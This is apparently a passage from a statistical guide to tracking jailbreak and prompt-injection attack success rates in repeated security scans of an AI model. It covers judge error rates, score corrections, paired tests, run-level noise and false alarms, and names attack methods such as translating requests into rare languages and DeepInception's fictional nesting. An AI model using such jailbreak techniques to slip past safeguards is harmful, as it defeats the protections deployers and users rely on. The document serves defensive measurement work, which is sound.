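Nguyen and colleagues also compared eight jailbreak methods on three models, and the difference between judges' scores depended on the attack. When requests were translated into rarely used languages, the refusal list counted 96.0% of attacks as successful and Qwen3 counted 2.7%. Of 50 final answers from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase but gave no help with the request. For DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier reported 0% and Qwen3 37.3%. A company that changes its judge therefore can't make its old scores comparable with new ones by multiplying them by a constant.

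### How judge errors bias the score

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes, and 1 − FPR is its specificity. Let a be the true success rate. The judge marks a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the remaining 1 − a, so

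expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose the judge in the invented example has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. Solving the formula for a gives true rates of 9.3% for the first Monday, when the ASR was 12%, and 13.3% for the second, when it was 15%. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the assistant really became weaker, and its true rate rose by four points while the ASR rose by three.

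But the true rate could also have stayed at 9.3%. Here is the first Monday in counts, next to a second Monday on which only the FPR changed, from 5% to 8.3%:

| | First Monday | Second Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes in 1,000 attempts | 93 | 93 |
| Real successes the judge marked | 75 | 75 |
| Failed attacks the judge marked | 45 | 75 |
| Reported ASR | 12% | 15% |

The ASR can't distinguish between these two explanations, and neither can a larger scan.

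When true successes are rare, false positives affect the measured ASR far more than misses do. In the example, a one-point increase in FPR raises the ASR by about 0.9 points, compared with 0.09 for the same increase in TPR. If the judge began catching every real success, the ASR would rise only from 12% to 13.9%.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a judge's errors will shift the measured attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and rates of 76% and 16% on the second.

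### Why a model update can change the error rates

A judge's error rates can change even when the judge is frozen, because they also depend on the answers it grades. Suppose the company's judge is a list of refusal phrases and the assistant has always refused with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." After the supplier updates the model, the assistant sometimes refuses with "Let's get back to your order" instead. The list doesn't include that phrase, so the judge counts the answer as a successful attack. If 30 of the 907 failed attacks get the new wording, the FPR rises from 5% to 8.3% and the ASR from 12% to 15%.

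A change in the assistant's style can also make the judge miss successful attacks. An updated assistant might answer "I'm sorry to hear that. I've approved your refund", and a judge that checks for a list of refusal phrases would record a refusal because the answer contains "I'm sorry".

This happens with language models too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in an unusual style. Both a rule-based judge and one based on GPT-4 often mistook these answers for harmful behaviour, a mistake they rarely made with other models. If a supplier had switched a company to a model with that style, the company's trend line would have wrongly shown a security failure.

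Tone alone can affect a model's verdict. In a side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, three models rated ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone while preserving their information lowered the average rating by 0.44 points with one model and 1.95 with another. The models rated quality, not attack success, so we can't estimate the error in an ASR from these results. But a model update often changes tone, which could also shift a judge's verdicts on attack success.

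### Freezing the judge and re-scoring old answers

The company should still freeze its judge, since that removes one of the two ways the error rates can change. Nguyen and colleagues recommend storing the judge's version, instructions and generation settings, the code that extracts its score, the threshold for success, and any outputs the code couldn't interpret. A judge with downloadable weights is easier to keep than a hosted one, which the provider may update or retire.

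A simple way to check whether a hosted judge has changed is to have it rescore the same few hundred old answers with every scan. If the verdicts move by more than the judge's usual randomness, the judge has changed. This check can't detect the refusal problem, because the stored answers are all in the old style.

When the company adopts a better judge, it can re-score every past scan and redraw the whole line, provided it has kept the full transcripts, including any tool calls. Suppose it replaces the word list after the second Monday, and the new judge gives 9% for the first scan and 9.5% for the second. Most of the rise from 12% to 15% then came from the word list. If the company had re-scored only the latest scan, its chart would have shown a drop from 12% to 9.5%, which someone would probably have mistaken for an improvement.

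Erez and colleagues paid $5.25 per scan for Grok's verdicts. At that price, re-scoring a year of weekly scans would cost about $270. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a team can reuse its hand labels to measure a new judge's error rates by running the judge on the answers it has already labelled.

Re-scoring has a limit with adaptive attacks that use a judge to choose the next prompt or to stop after an apparent success. A better judge would have chosen different prompts or let the attack continue, and re-scoring can't recover answers the target never gave. Nguyen and colleagues advise separating the judge that guides the attack from the one that produces the final score. The company can then replace the scoring judge and re-score, but replacing the guiding judge starts a new series.

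### Labelling answers by hand in every period

The company needs fresh labels on current answers to tell whether the judge's error rates have changed. In each scan, or at least after each known update, someone should label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdict or the date of the scan. The Monday scan has 200 probes, so one randomly chosen attempt from each is a convenient sample. The sample should include attacks that the judge marked as failed, because otherwise the company can't learn about successful attacks that the judge missed.

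Two hundred labels give only rough estimates of the TPR and FPR. With a true rate of 9.3%, the sample would contain about 19 successes and 181 failures, so the standard error would be about 9 points for the TPR and 1.6 for the FPR. The company could easily miss a rise in the FPR from 5% to 8.3%, because that is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference between two such samples. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 900 labelled failures per scan, which is nearly the whole scan.

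The company can check for false positives with less work by reading every answer that the judge flagged, which in the example means 120 answers from the first Monday and 150 from the second. If the FPR rose and the assistant stayed the same, the reviewer will confirm about 75 successes in each scan. If the assistant became weaker instead, the reviewer will confirm about 75 in the first and 107 in the second. Apart from the reviewer's own mistakes, this check removes all false positives from the score, so the judge's only remaining errors are the successes it missed. For a system with a low ASR, this is probably the best use of a reviewer's first few hours.

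### Correcting the score

With error rates from labelled answers, a company can turn the bias formula around. Epidemiologists have done this since Rogan and Gladen described it in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and several papers now apply it to language-model judges. If p is the observed ASR, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true rate is

â = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This calculation turned 12% and 15% into 9.3% and 13.3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in terms of sensitivity and specificity, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in the form above for a model's failure rate. The calculation requires a judge that does better than random guessing, meaning its TPR is larger than its FPR.

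The corrected score needs a wider interval than the raw one, because the error rates are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard error as

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − â)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + â² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR),

where n is the number of answers the judge scored, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. For the first Monday, with 200 labels, it comes to 2.6 points. The corrected rate is 9.3%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. More attempts would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

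Lee and colleagues tested a version of this interval, adjusted slightly for small samples, in 10,000 simulated evaluations per setting. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out. On real human preferences between chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to tell whether a three-point change is real.

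Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts from the success rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how typical that sample is of the whole scan:

â = (hand-labelled rate) + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers).

The basic method sets λ to 1, while a refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance. In the example, the best value is about 0.6. Suppose the reviewer finds 20 successes among the 200 labelled answers (10%), and the judge flags 13% of those answers but 12% of the whole scan. The sample apparently contains slightly too many successes, so the estimate is 10% + 0.6 × (12% − 13%), or 9.4%.

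A company with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and report the reviewer's rate. For the first Monday, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.6 | 1.6 points |

Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge and using the same number of hand labels alone. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time for Rogan–Gladen to do better, even with a scan of unlimited size. At a true rate of 9.3%, the threshold rises to about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons was accurate enough.

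Rogan–Gladen can reuse old labels when the true rate changes, provided the judge's error rates haven't, whereas Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Suppose the true rate rises from 9.3% to 13.3%, the judge stays the same, and the company uses only the first Monday's labels to correct the second Monday's score. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 13.3%, while prediction-powered inference gives 11.1% with λ = 0.6 and 12.3% with λ = 1. A company that labels fresh answers in every scan should prefer prediction-powered inference. One that can label only occasionally has to use Rogan–Gladen and assume the judge's error rates haven't changed.

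These standard errors assume that all answers are independent, but repeated attempts with one probe are correlated. A bootstrap can account for that correlation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to correct for errors in GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. The judge had a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. A security team can do the same by resampling whole probes, each with all its attempts. The result still leaves out run-level noise, which the team has to add from its A/A scans.

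### When correction makes matters worse

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by TPR − FPR, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Any error in the observed ASR therefore grows by a third when J is 0.75 and tenfold when J is 0.1. The formula can also give negative rates when few attacks succeed. If J is 0.75, the FPR is 5% and the observed ASR is 4%, the corrected rate is −1.3%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but the sensible conclusion is that the judge produces too many false positives to measure a system this resistant.

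Using one set of error rates for two different systems can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler tested this by comparing the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
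| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Using separate error rates for each model avoided that false conclusion, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

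Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. But passing this check doesn't make it safe to use the same correction for both models. In mathematics, the two values didn't clearly differ, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a definite lead when the models were practically level.

In a security trend, the two models are last month's assistant and this month's. If the new refusal style raises the FPR to 8.3% and the company corrects both scans with the old error rates, it gets corrected ASRs of 9.3% and 13.3%, so the correction increases the false rise from three points to four. Comparing only J could also miss the problem. If the TPR and the FPR both rose by 3.3 points, J would stay at 0.75 while the measured ASR rose from 12% to 15.3% with no change in security. The company should compare the TPR and the FPR separately.

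Correcting the attack success rate (ASR) for the judge's errors is worth doing when the judge is fairly accurate and the labels come from the same scan as the score. Without fresh labels, it is safer to plot the raw ASR, report the judge's last known true and false positive rates beside it, and have someone read the flagged answers whenever the ASR jumps.

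## Testing whether two scans differ

Even if the company has read the flagged answers from both Mondays and found that the judge's error rates held steady, the rise from 12% to 15% could still be chance. Four calculations on the same two scans give p-values from 0.002 to 0.29, depending on which kinds of variation the company includes in the standard error.

Much recent work on this problem starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats a language model test as an experiment and applies methods that other sciences already use. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score, accounting for related groups of questions, comparing two models question by question, and checking in advance whether the test is large enough. The paper is written for people comparing two models, but the same formulas work for comparing one assistant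 in two different weeks.

Each of the four calculations divides the difference between the scans by its standard error:

z = difference / standard error of the difference.

If nothing has changed, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty, so a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

### Four calculations for the same rise

The simplest calculation treats all 2,000 attempts as independent. If nothing changed, the best estimate of the success rate is the average of the two scans, 13.5%, and the standard error of the difference is

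√(2 × 0.135 × 0.865 / 1,000) = 1.53 points.

That gives z = 1.96 and p = 0.05, at the conventional threshold. The calculation would be correct if every attempt used a different probe drawn at random, but the company sent each probe five times. Miller warns that pooling repeated answers to the same question gives the wrong standard error.

The company can correct for the repeats with the design effect of 3.4 from its A/A scans. The standard error grows to 1.53 × √3.4, or 2.82 points, so z = 1.06 and p = 0.29. Corrections this large also occur on real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%.

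This clustered calculation treats the two scans as unrelated, as if the company had drawn 200 new probes for the second Monday. In fact it used the same ones, so it can compare each probe with itself, which leaves only the luck of single attempts. In the A/A scans, the within-probe variance was about 40% of p(1 − p), which comes to 0.0467 at a success rate of 13.5%. The standard error is then

√(2 × 0.0467 / 1,000) = 0.97 points,

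so z = 3.1 and p = 0.002. Luck in single attempts is a poor explanation for the rise. Something else differed between the two Mondays, but it may have been the provider's servers and not the assistant.

To allow for that, the company has to add the run-level noise of 1.5 points that it measured in its A/A scans. Each scan has its own shift, so the variance enters twice:

√(0.97² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.33 points.

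Now z = 1.29 and p = 0.20.

| Calculation | Standard error | z | p | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 1.53 points | 1.96 | 0.05 | Would 1,000 different random probes in each scan differ this much by chance? |
| Clustered by probe | 2.82 points | 1.06 | 0.29 | Would two scans with separate random sets of 200 probes differ this much? |
| Paired by probe | 0.97 points | 3.1 | 0.002 | Did these probes do better on the second Monday than luck in single attempts explains? |
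| Paired, with run-level noise | 2.33 points | 1.29 | 0.20 | Did the assistant change by more than scans on different days usually vary? |

The company wants to know whether its assistant changed, so the last row is the relevant one. The 95% interval for the change is −1.6 to +7.6 points. The assistant may have become much weaker or slightly stronger, and the company can't tell which from these two scans. If the scanner had written new probes each week, the company would instead have to add the run-level noise to the clustered calculation, which would give a standard error of 3.5 points and a p-value of about 0.4.

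The estimate of 1.5 points came from only five A/A scans, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.6 points. The p-value would be 0.03 if the true value were 0.7, and 0.65 if it were 4.6. A t-distribution with four degrees of freedom partly accounts for the small number of scans and gives a p-value of about 0.27. Running more A/A scans would therefore help the company more than using a more sophisticated test.

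Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. In the invented example, leaving out run-level noise makes the paired standard error 58% too small.

Pairing is still worth doing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two models that solve about half of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval. To reach p < 0.05, their scores must differ by 11 points if the analyst ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers per problem. Wang also used 500 software tasks to compare two versions of a model saved during training. The unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing gave z = 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive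 training checkpoints raised z to 3.5.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

People often compare two scans by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. The simple intervals for the two Mondays, 10.0% to 14.0% and 12.8% to 17.2%, overlap by 1.2 percentage points, yet a test based on the same formula gives p = 0.05.

Two intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores is larger than 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. A test of the difference requires a gap of only 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), because the two scores are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. If the standard errors are equal, the first gap is 41% larger than the second, so requiring separate intervals amounts to testing at about p = 0.006. This is stricter still for paired scans, because the separate intervals don't account for the shared probes.

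Separate intervals can also make a change look clearer than it is. If the second Monday had produced 164 successes, its simple interval would have run from 14.1% to 18.7%, entirely above the first Monday's. But the p-value for that rise would be 0.06 after accounting for run-level noise. The company should calculate one interval for the difference and check whether it includes zero.

### These probes or all attacks of the same kind

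An attack success rate could rise from 12% to 15% because nearly every probe became a little more effective. It could also rise because six probes that never worked began to work every time. For the 200 probes in the scan, the two cases are equally large changes. They are different evidence about attacks in general, because another random set of 200 might have included four of the newly effective attacks, or eight. The standard error for a claim about all such attacks therefore has an extra part,

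√(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) = 1.2 points,

which brings the total from 2.3 points to about 2.6.

In general the extra variance is ω²/M, where M is the number of probes and ω² measures how much the true change varies from probe to probe. It is zero if every probe changes by the same amount. More attempts per probe don't reduce it, but more probes do.

Wang uses "prediction noise" for the randomness in a model's answers and "data noise" for the luck in choosing the questions. Only prediction noise matters for a claim about one particular set of questions. Wang thinks people rarely want to make such claims, but gives the driving theory test, whose questions are published, as an exception. A security regression test seems to be another. If six probes have started to extract customer data, the engineers have six faults to fix, whether or not those probes are representative of other attacks. But to report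 that its assistant "has become more vulnerable to prompt injection", the company needs to account for both kinds of noise.

The test also needs a random sample. Miller treats the questions as a draw from a huge unseen population of similar questions, which is a convenient assumption for an exam. But people often add a prompt to an attack library because it worked somewhere, and no standard error corrects for that selection.

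### Procedures for two scans

When a scan makes one attempt per probe, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores every probe that gave the same result twice and counts the rest. Let b be the number of probes that failed in the first scan and succeeded in the second, and c the number that did the reverse. If nothing changed, each of these probes was equally likely to move either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. With enough of them,

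z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose the company had sent each probe only once, with 24 successes on the first Monday and 30 on the second. If 12 probes had begun to work and 6 had stopped, the exact coin-toss calculation gives p = 0.24. If 6 had begun to work and none had stopped, the totals would be the same but the p-value would be 0.03. The test can't be run from the two totals alone, so it helps to keep results for every probe. When only the totals are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error, with one answer per question, is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a single score with success rate p on n questions.

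With several attempts per probe, the company can work with differences. For probe i, let dᵢ be its success rate in the second scan minus its rate in the first, and let d̄ be the average over the M probes. Miller's paired standard error is

√[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (M(M − 1)) ].

The differences vary partly because the real change is larger for some probes than for others. This formula therefore already includes ω², and it suits a claim about attacks in general. If six probes went from never working to always working, the formula would give about 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the within-probe variance alone. The company then adds run-level noise as before.

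Some probes are near-copies of each other, such as 20 requests inside the same role-play story. A fix for the story would change all 20 together, so they don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Miller's clustered version adds up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each family of probes before squaring:

(1/M) × √[ Σ over families (Σ within family (dᵢ − d̄))² ].

A bootstrap can do the same job without a formula. The company resamples whole probes, each with all ten of its attempts, and recalculates the difference between the two Mondays each time. If the probes come in families, it resamples whole families.

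The details of the test matter. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed, describes a simulation in which a model with a true accuracy of 70% answers 200 questions five times each. Indeed's engineers repeated the simulation 2,000 times with several kinds of bootstrap.

| What the bootstrap resamples | How often the 95% interval was right | Average width |
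|---|---|---|
| Questions, with all five answers to each | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Questions, then answers within each question | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Questions, with one random answer to each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Questions, with the majority answer to each | 0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling the answers as well as the questions counts the randomness in the answers roughly twice. The majority-answer version fails because a majority of several answers is right more often than a single answer, so its intervals estimate the accuracy of the majority answer instead of a single answer. A security team would make a similar mistake if it marked each probe as a success when at least three of its five attempts succeeded, then treated the share of successful probes as the per-attempt success rate.

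For a claim about only these 200 probes, the company should keep all of them in every resampling round and resample only the attempts within each probe and scan. With five attempts, the resulting intervals will be about a tenth too narrow, so the company should widen them to compensate.

A permutation test assumes that nothing changed between the scans, so any of the ten attempts with a given probe could have landed on either Monday. For each probe, the company randomly shuffles the ten attempts into two groups of five, then recalculates the overall difference. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference of at least three points in either direction. In the example, it should be close to the 0.002 from the paired calculation.

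Like that calculation, bootstraps and permutation tests by probe ignore run-level noise. They assume that repeated answers are independent given the question, but all the attempts in a scan share the same shift, and shuffling them can't reveal it. A company with several scan days before and after a change can shuffle whole days instead, which does account for run-level noise. With three days on each side, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four days on each side, there are 70 ways, and the smallest is 0.03.

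### What garak's intervals include

garak added bootstrap intervals in version 0.14.1, according to AppSec Santa, a site that catalogues security tools. They are on by default. garak draws 10,000 resamples for each interval and sends each prompt five times unless the user changes the settings. Users with older reports can run a separate tool, rebuild_cis, to add intervals to them, which helps a team that wants error bars on last year's results.

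garak describes the intervals as covering "sampling uncertainty", but its developers don't specify whether the bootstrap resamples whole prompts or single outputs. For data like the invented scan's, the choice would change the first Monday's interval from about 8.3–15.7% (whole prompts) to 10.0–14.0% (single outputs). It also affects the rule that an interval needs at least 30 results. If these are outputs, six prompts at the default setting are enough, and six prompts say little about a whole family of attacks. A user who needs to know can recalculate the interval from garak's full log by resampling prompts.

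garak's documentation is also inconsistent about detector errors. The guide to its settings requires figures on the detector's accuracy, although the reporting guide allows intervals without them. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that those figures come from benchmark answers labelled partly by people and partly by language models, and that the developers haven't tested every detector.

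Garak's intervals don't measure run-level noise, because each is calculated from a single scan. Garak also makes a separate interval for each pairing of a prompt family with a detector, but none for the difference between two scans. The intervals are a useful warning about small samples, but a company that wants to test whether a change is real has to export the results and do its own calculation.

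### Small counts and zeros

All the formulas that use 1.96 assume that an average follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. By the central limit theorem (CLT), this is approximately true when there are many independent results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for this approximation. They simulated 20,000 tests at each of several sizes. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it contained the true rate less often.

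The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) is least reliable when no attack succeeds, because it then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that no attack could succeed. A bootstrap also gives zero, because every resample of 200 failed attacks contains 200 failed attacks. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

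Wilson's interval avoids these problems:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 2 successes in 200, Wilson's 95% interval is 0.3% to 3.6%, and the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is 0.1% to 3.6%. The exact interval contains every success rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of 2 or fewer successes and at least a 2.5% chance of 2 or more. The exact method is guaranteed to capture the true rate at least 95% of the time, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one.

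The disagreement with Miller is narrower than the title suggests. Miller relies on the CLT for tests with many questions, and Bowyer's group accepts it for tests with thousands. In Indeed's simulation with 200 questions, the normal approximation was right 94.7% of the time, nearly the same as the bootstrap, but the simulation used an accuracy of 70%, where the approximation works well. For the Monday scan's overall score of 12%, either approach is probably good enough. For a category with 20 probes, or an assistant that almost never fails, the company should follow Bowyer.

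Wilson's interval and the exact interval both assume independent attempts, so five attempts per probe need another method. Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, in which each group of related results has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. The model has two unknowns, the average rate θ and a number that controls how alike the groups are. They draw many random pairs of values for these unknowns, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and compute the interval for θ from the weighted draws. In their simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method that gave correct intervals at every sample size. They generated the data from the same model, which favored this method, but it generally did at least as well as the CLT when they changed the distribution of the true rates.

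The company may one day see no successes in 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so the company can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

Repeated attempts weaken that claim. Suppose the 200 attempts come from 40 probes sent five times each. With the correlation of 0.6 from the example, the limit is about 3.7% under a beta-binomial model. If all five attempts with a probe always gave the same result, the limit would be 7.2%. The company can't estimate the correlation from a scan without any successes, because the results don't vary. It has to use the correlation from earlier scans or assume that attempts with the same probe always agree. The limit also rises if the judge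 misses successes. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit for 200 independent attempts goes from 1.5% to 1.9%.

If the first scan had no successful attacks, the second needs several to show that the assistant has become worse. With one attempt at each of 200 probes, a rise from zero to five successes gives p = 0.06 by McNemar's exact test, and a rise to six gives p = 0.03. The test is needed only to claim that the assistant has become worse since the last scan. A single confirmed success, such as a leak of customer data, proves that the attack can work, and a company should act on it without waiting for more.

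### How large a change two scans can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the smallest change that a test with 5% false alarms will detect 80% of the time. Adapted to scans, with a run-level term that Miller's version doesn't have, it is

smallest change = 2.8 × √[ ω²/M + 2σ²_W/(MkD) + 2σ²_R/D ],

where k is the number of attempts per probe each day, D is the number of scan days in each period, and σ²_W and σ²_R are the within-probe and run-level variances. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false alarms, and 0.84, for the 80% power. For a claim about only these probes, the company sets ω² to zero.

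With one scan on each Monday, the smallest change the test can reliably detect is 2.8 × 2.33, or about 6.5 points. A true rise of three points would reach p < 0.05 only about one time in four. Because an observed rise must be at least 4.6 points to reach that threshold, the company would overestimate a three-point rise by at least half whenever the test detected it.

| Plan for each period | Attempts | Smallest change detected |
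|---|---|---|
| One day, 5 attempts per probe | 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| One day, 20 attempts per probe | 4,000 | 6.1 points |
| Three days, 5 attempts per probe each day | 3,000 | 3.8 points |
| Five days, 1 attempt per probe each day | 1,000 | 3.8 points |

Making four times as many attempts on the same day improves the result by less than half a point, because run-level noise accounts for more than four fifths of the variance. Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over five days works as well as running three full scans, provided the shifts on different days are independent.

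Published advice to collect more answers per question comes from settings without run-level noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. A company should measure its run-level noise before spending its budget on more answers per question.

When scans use new probes and the claim is about attacks in general, running more attempts per probe also does little to narrow the interval. By Indeed's formula, no number of attempts can shrink the interval below √r times its width with one attempt, where r is the correlation between attempts on the same probe. At r = 0.6, that limit is 77% of the one-attempt width, and five attempts already narrow the interval to 82%.

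Lowering the assistant's temperature to steady its answers may not help either. Miller describes a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

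Power calculations work when they include the right noise. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked this on stored results from small open models. For three pairs of models whose scores differed by 6 to 10 points, it calculated how many questions McNemar's test would need for 80% power, then drew that many questions at random 1,000 times per pair. The test detected the difference in 79.6% to 82.7% of the draws. Reusing stored answers leaves out any variation between days, so a live scan planned with the same calculation could have considerably lower power.

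These figures are for one planned comparison. A company that tests 20 categories every week will get false alarms much more often.

### Showing that security has not worsened

A p-value of 0.20 wouldn't support a claim by the company that the assistant is no weaker after a model update. A small or noisy scan will usually give a large p-value even if security has worsened.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The company first chooses a margin, the largest rise in the attack success rate that it would accept. It then assumes that the true rise is at least that large and looks for evidence against it. When only a worsening matters, statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The company can make the claim at the 5% level if

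observed change + 1.645 × standard error < margin.

A full equivalence test adds a second test in the other direction to rule out a large improvement too. This is useful when the company wants to show that a new scanner or judge gives the same scores as the old one.

With a standard error of 2.33 points, the second term is 3.8 points. In the invented example, the observed rise is 3 points, so the company can rule out only a rise of more than 6.8 points. It can't show that the assistant has worsened, and it can show that it hasn't only if it would accept a rise of that size. If its margin were 3 points, the second score would have to be at least 0.8 points lower than the first to show that the assistant hasn't worsened.

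The company should therefore plan such a test before the update. If nothing has changed, the test needs a margin of about 2.5 standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing. With one scan before the update and one after, that margin is 5.8 points. To use a margin of 3 points, the company would need four full scans on separate days before the update and four after.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats the purpose, because any data will satisfy a wide enough margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts Kaplan's method for checking whether techniques for running models more efficiently change the quality of their answers. Kaplan fixed the equivalence bounds in advance. The method also compares two samples from the same model, much like an A/A scan, to confirm that the test finds no difference when there is none. It includes known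 changes to confirm that the test can detect them. A security team could create a known change by switching off one of its assistant's filters before a scan.

Small permitted increases can also add up. If the company accepts a rise of up to 3 points at each quarterly update and compares each version only with the previous one, the success rate could rise by 12 points in a year without any update failing the test. The company should also compare each new version with a fixed baseline.

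## Following a long series of scans: alarms and slopes

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If a company tests its score every week and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If it splits its results into 25 categories and tests each one every week, it runs 1,300 category tests a year and should expect about 65 false alarms from them.

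The expected number of false alarms is 65 whether or not the tests are independent, but the alarms can cluster because all 25 categories in a scan share its run-level noise. One unusually noisy scan can set off ten alarms at once.

### Testing many categories

The crudest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With 1,300 tests, the company would raise an alarm only if p < 0.00004. It would then have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the year, but the smallest change it could reliably detect would be about 1.8 times as large as before. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) also notes that this kind of guarantee can greatly reduce statistical power when there are many tests.

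A more forgiving approach is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. A team that investigates ten alarms can usually live with one of them being nothing. The standard method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

the i-th smallest p-value ≤ i × q / m,

where q is the FDR the team will accept. It then raises an alarm for that test and for every test with a smaller p-value.

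Suppose the five smallest p-values in one week's 25 categories are 0.001, 0.006, 0.011, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.10. With q = 10%, the first five limits are 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.016 and 0.020. The first three p-values are under their limits and the others aren't, so the company investigates three categories. Uncorrected tests at 5% would have flagged all five, and a Bonferroni correction at 10% would have flagged only the first.

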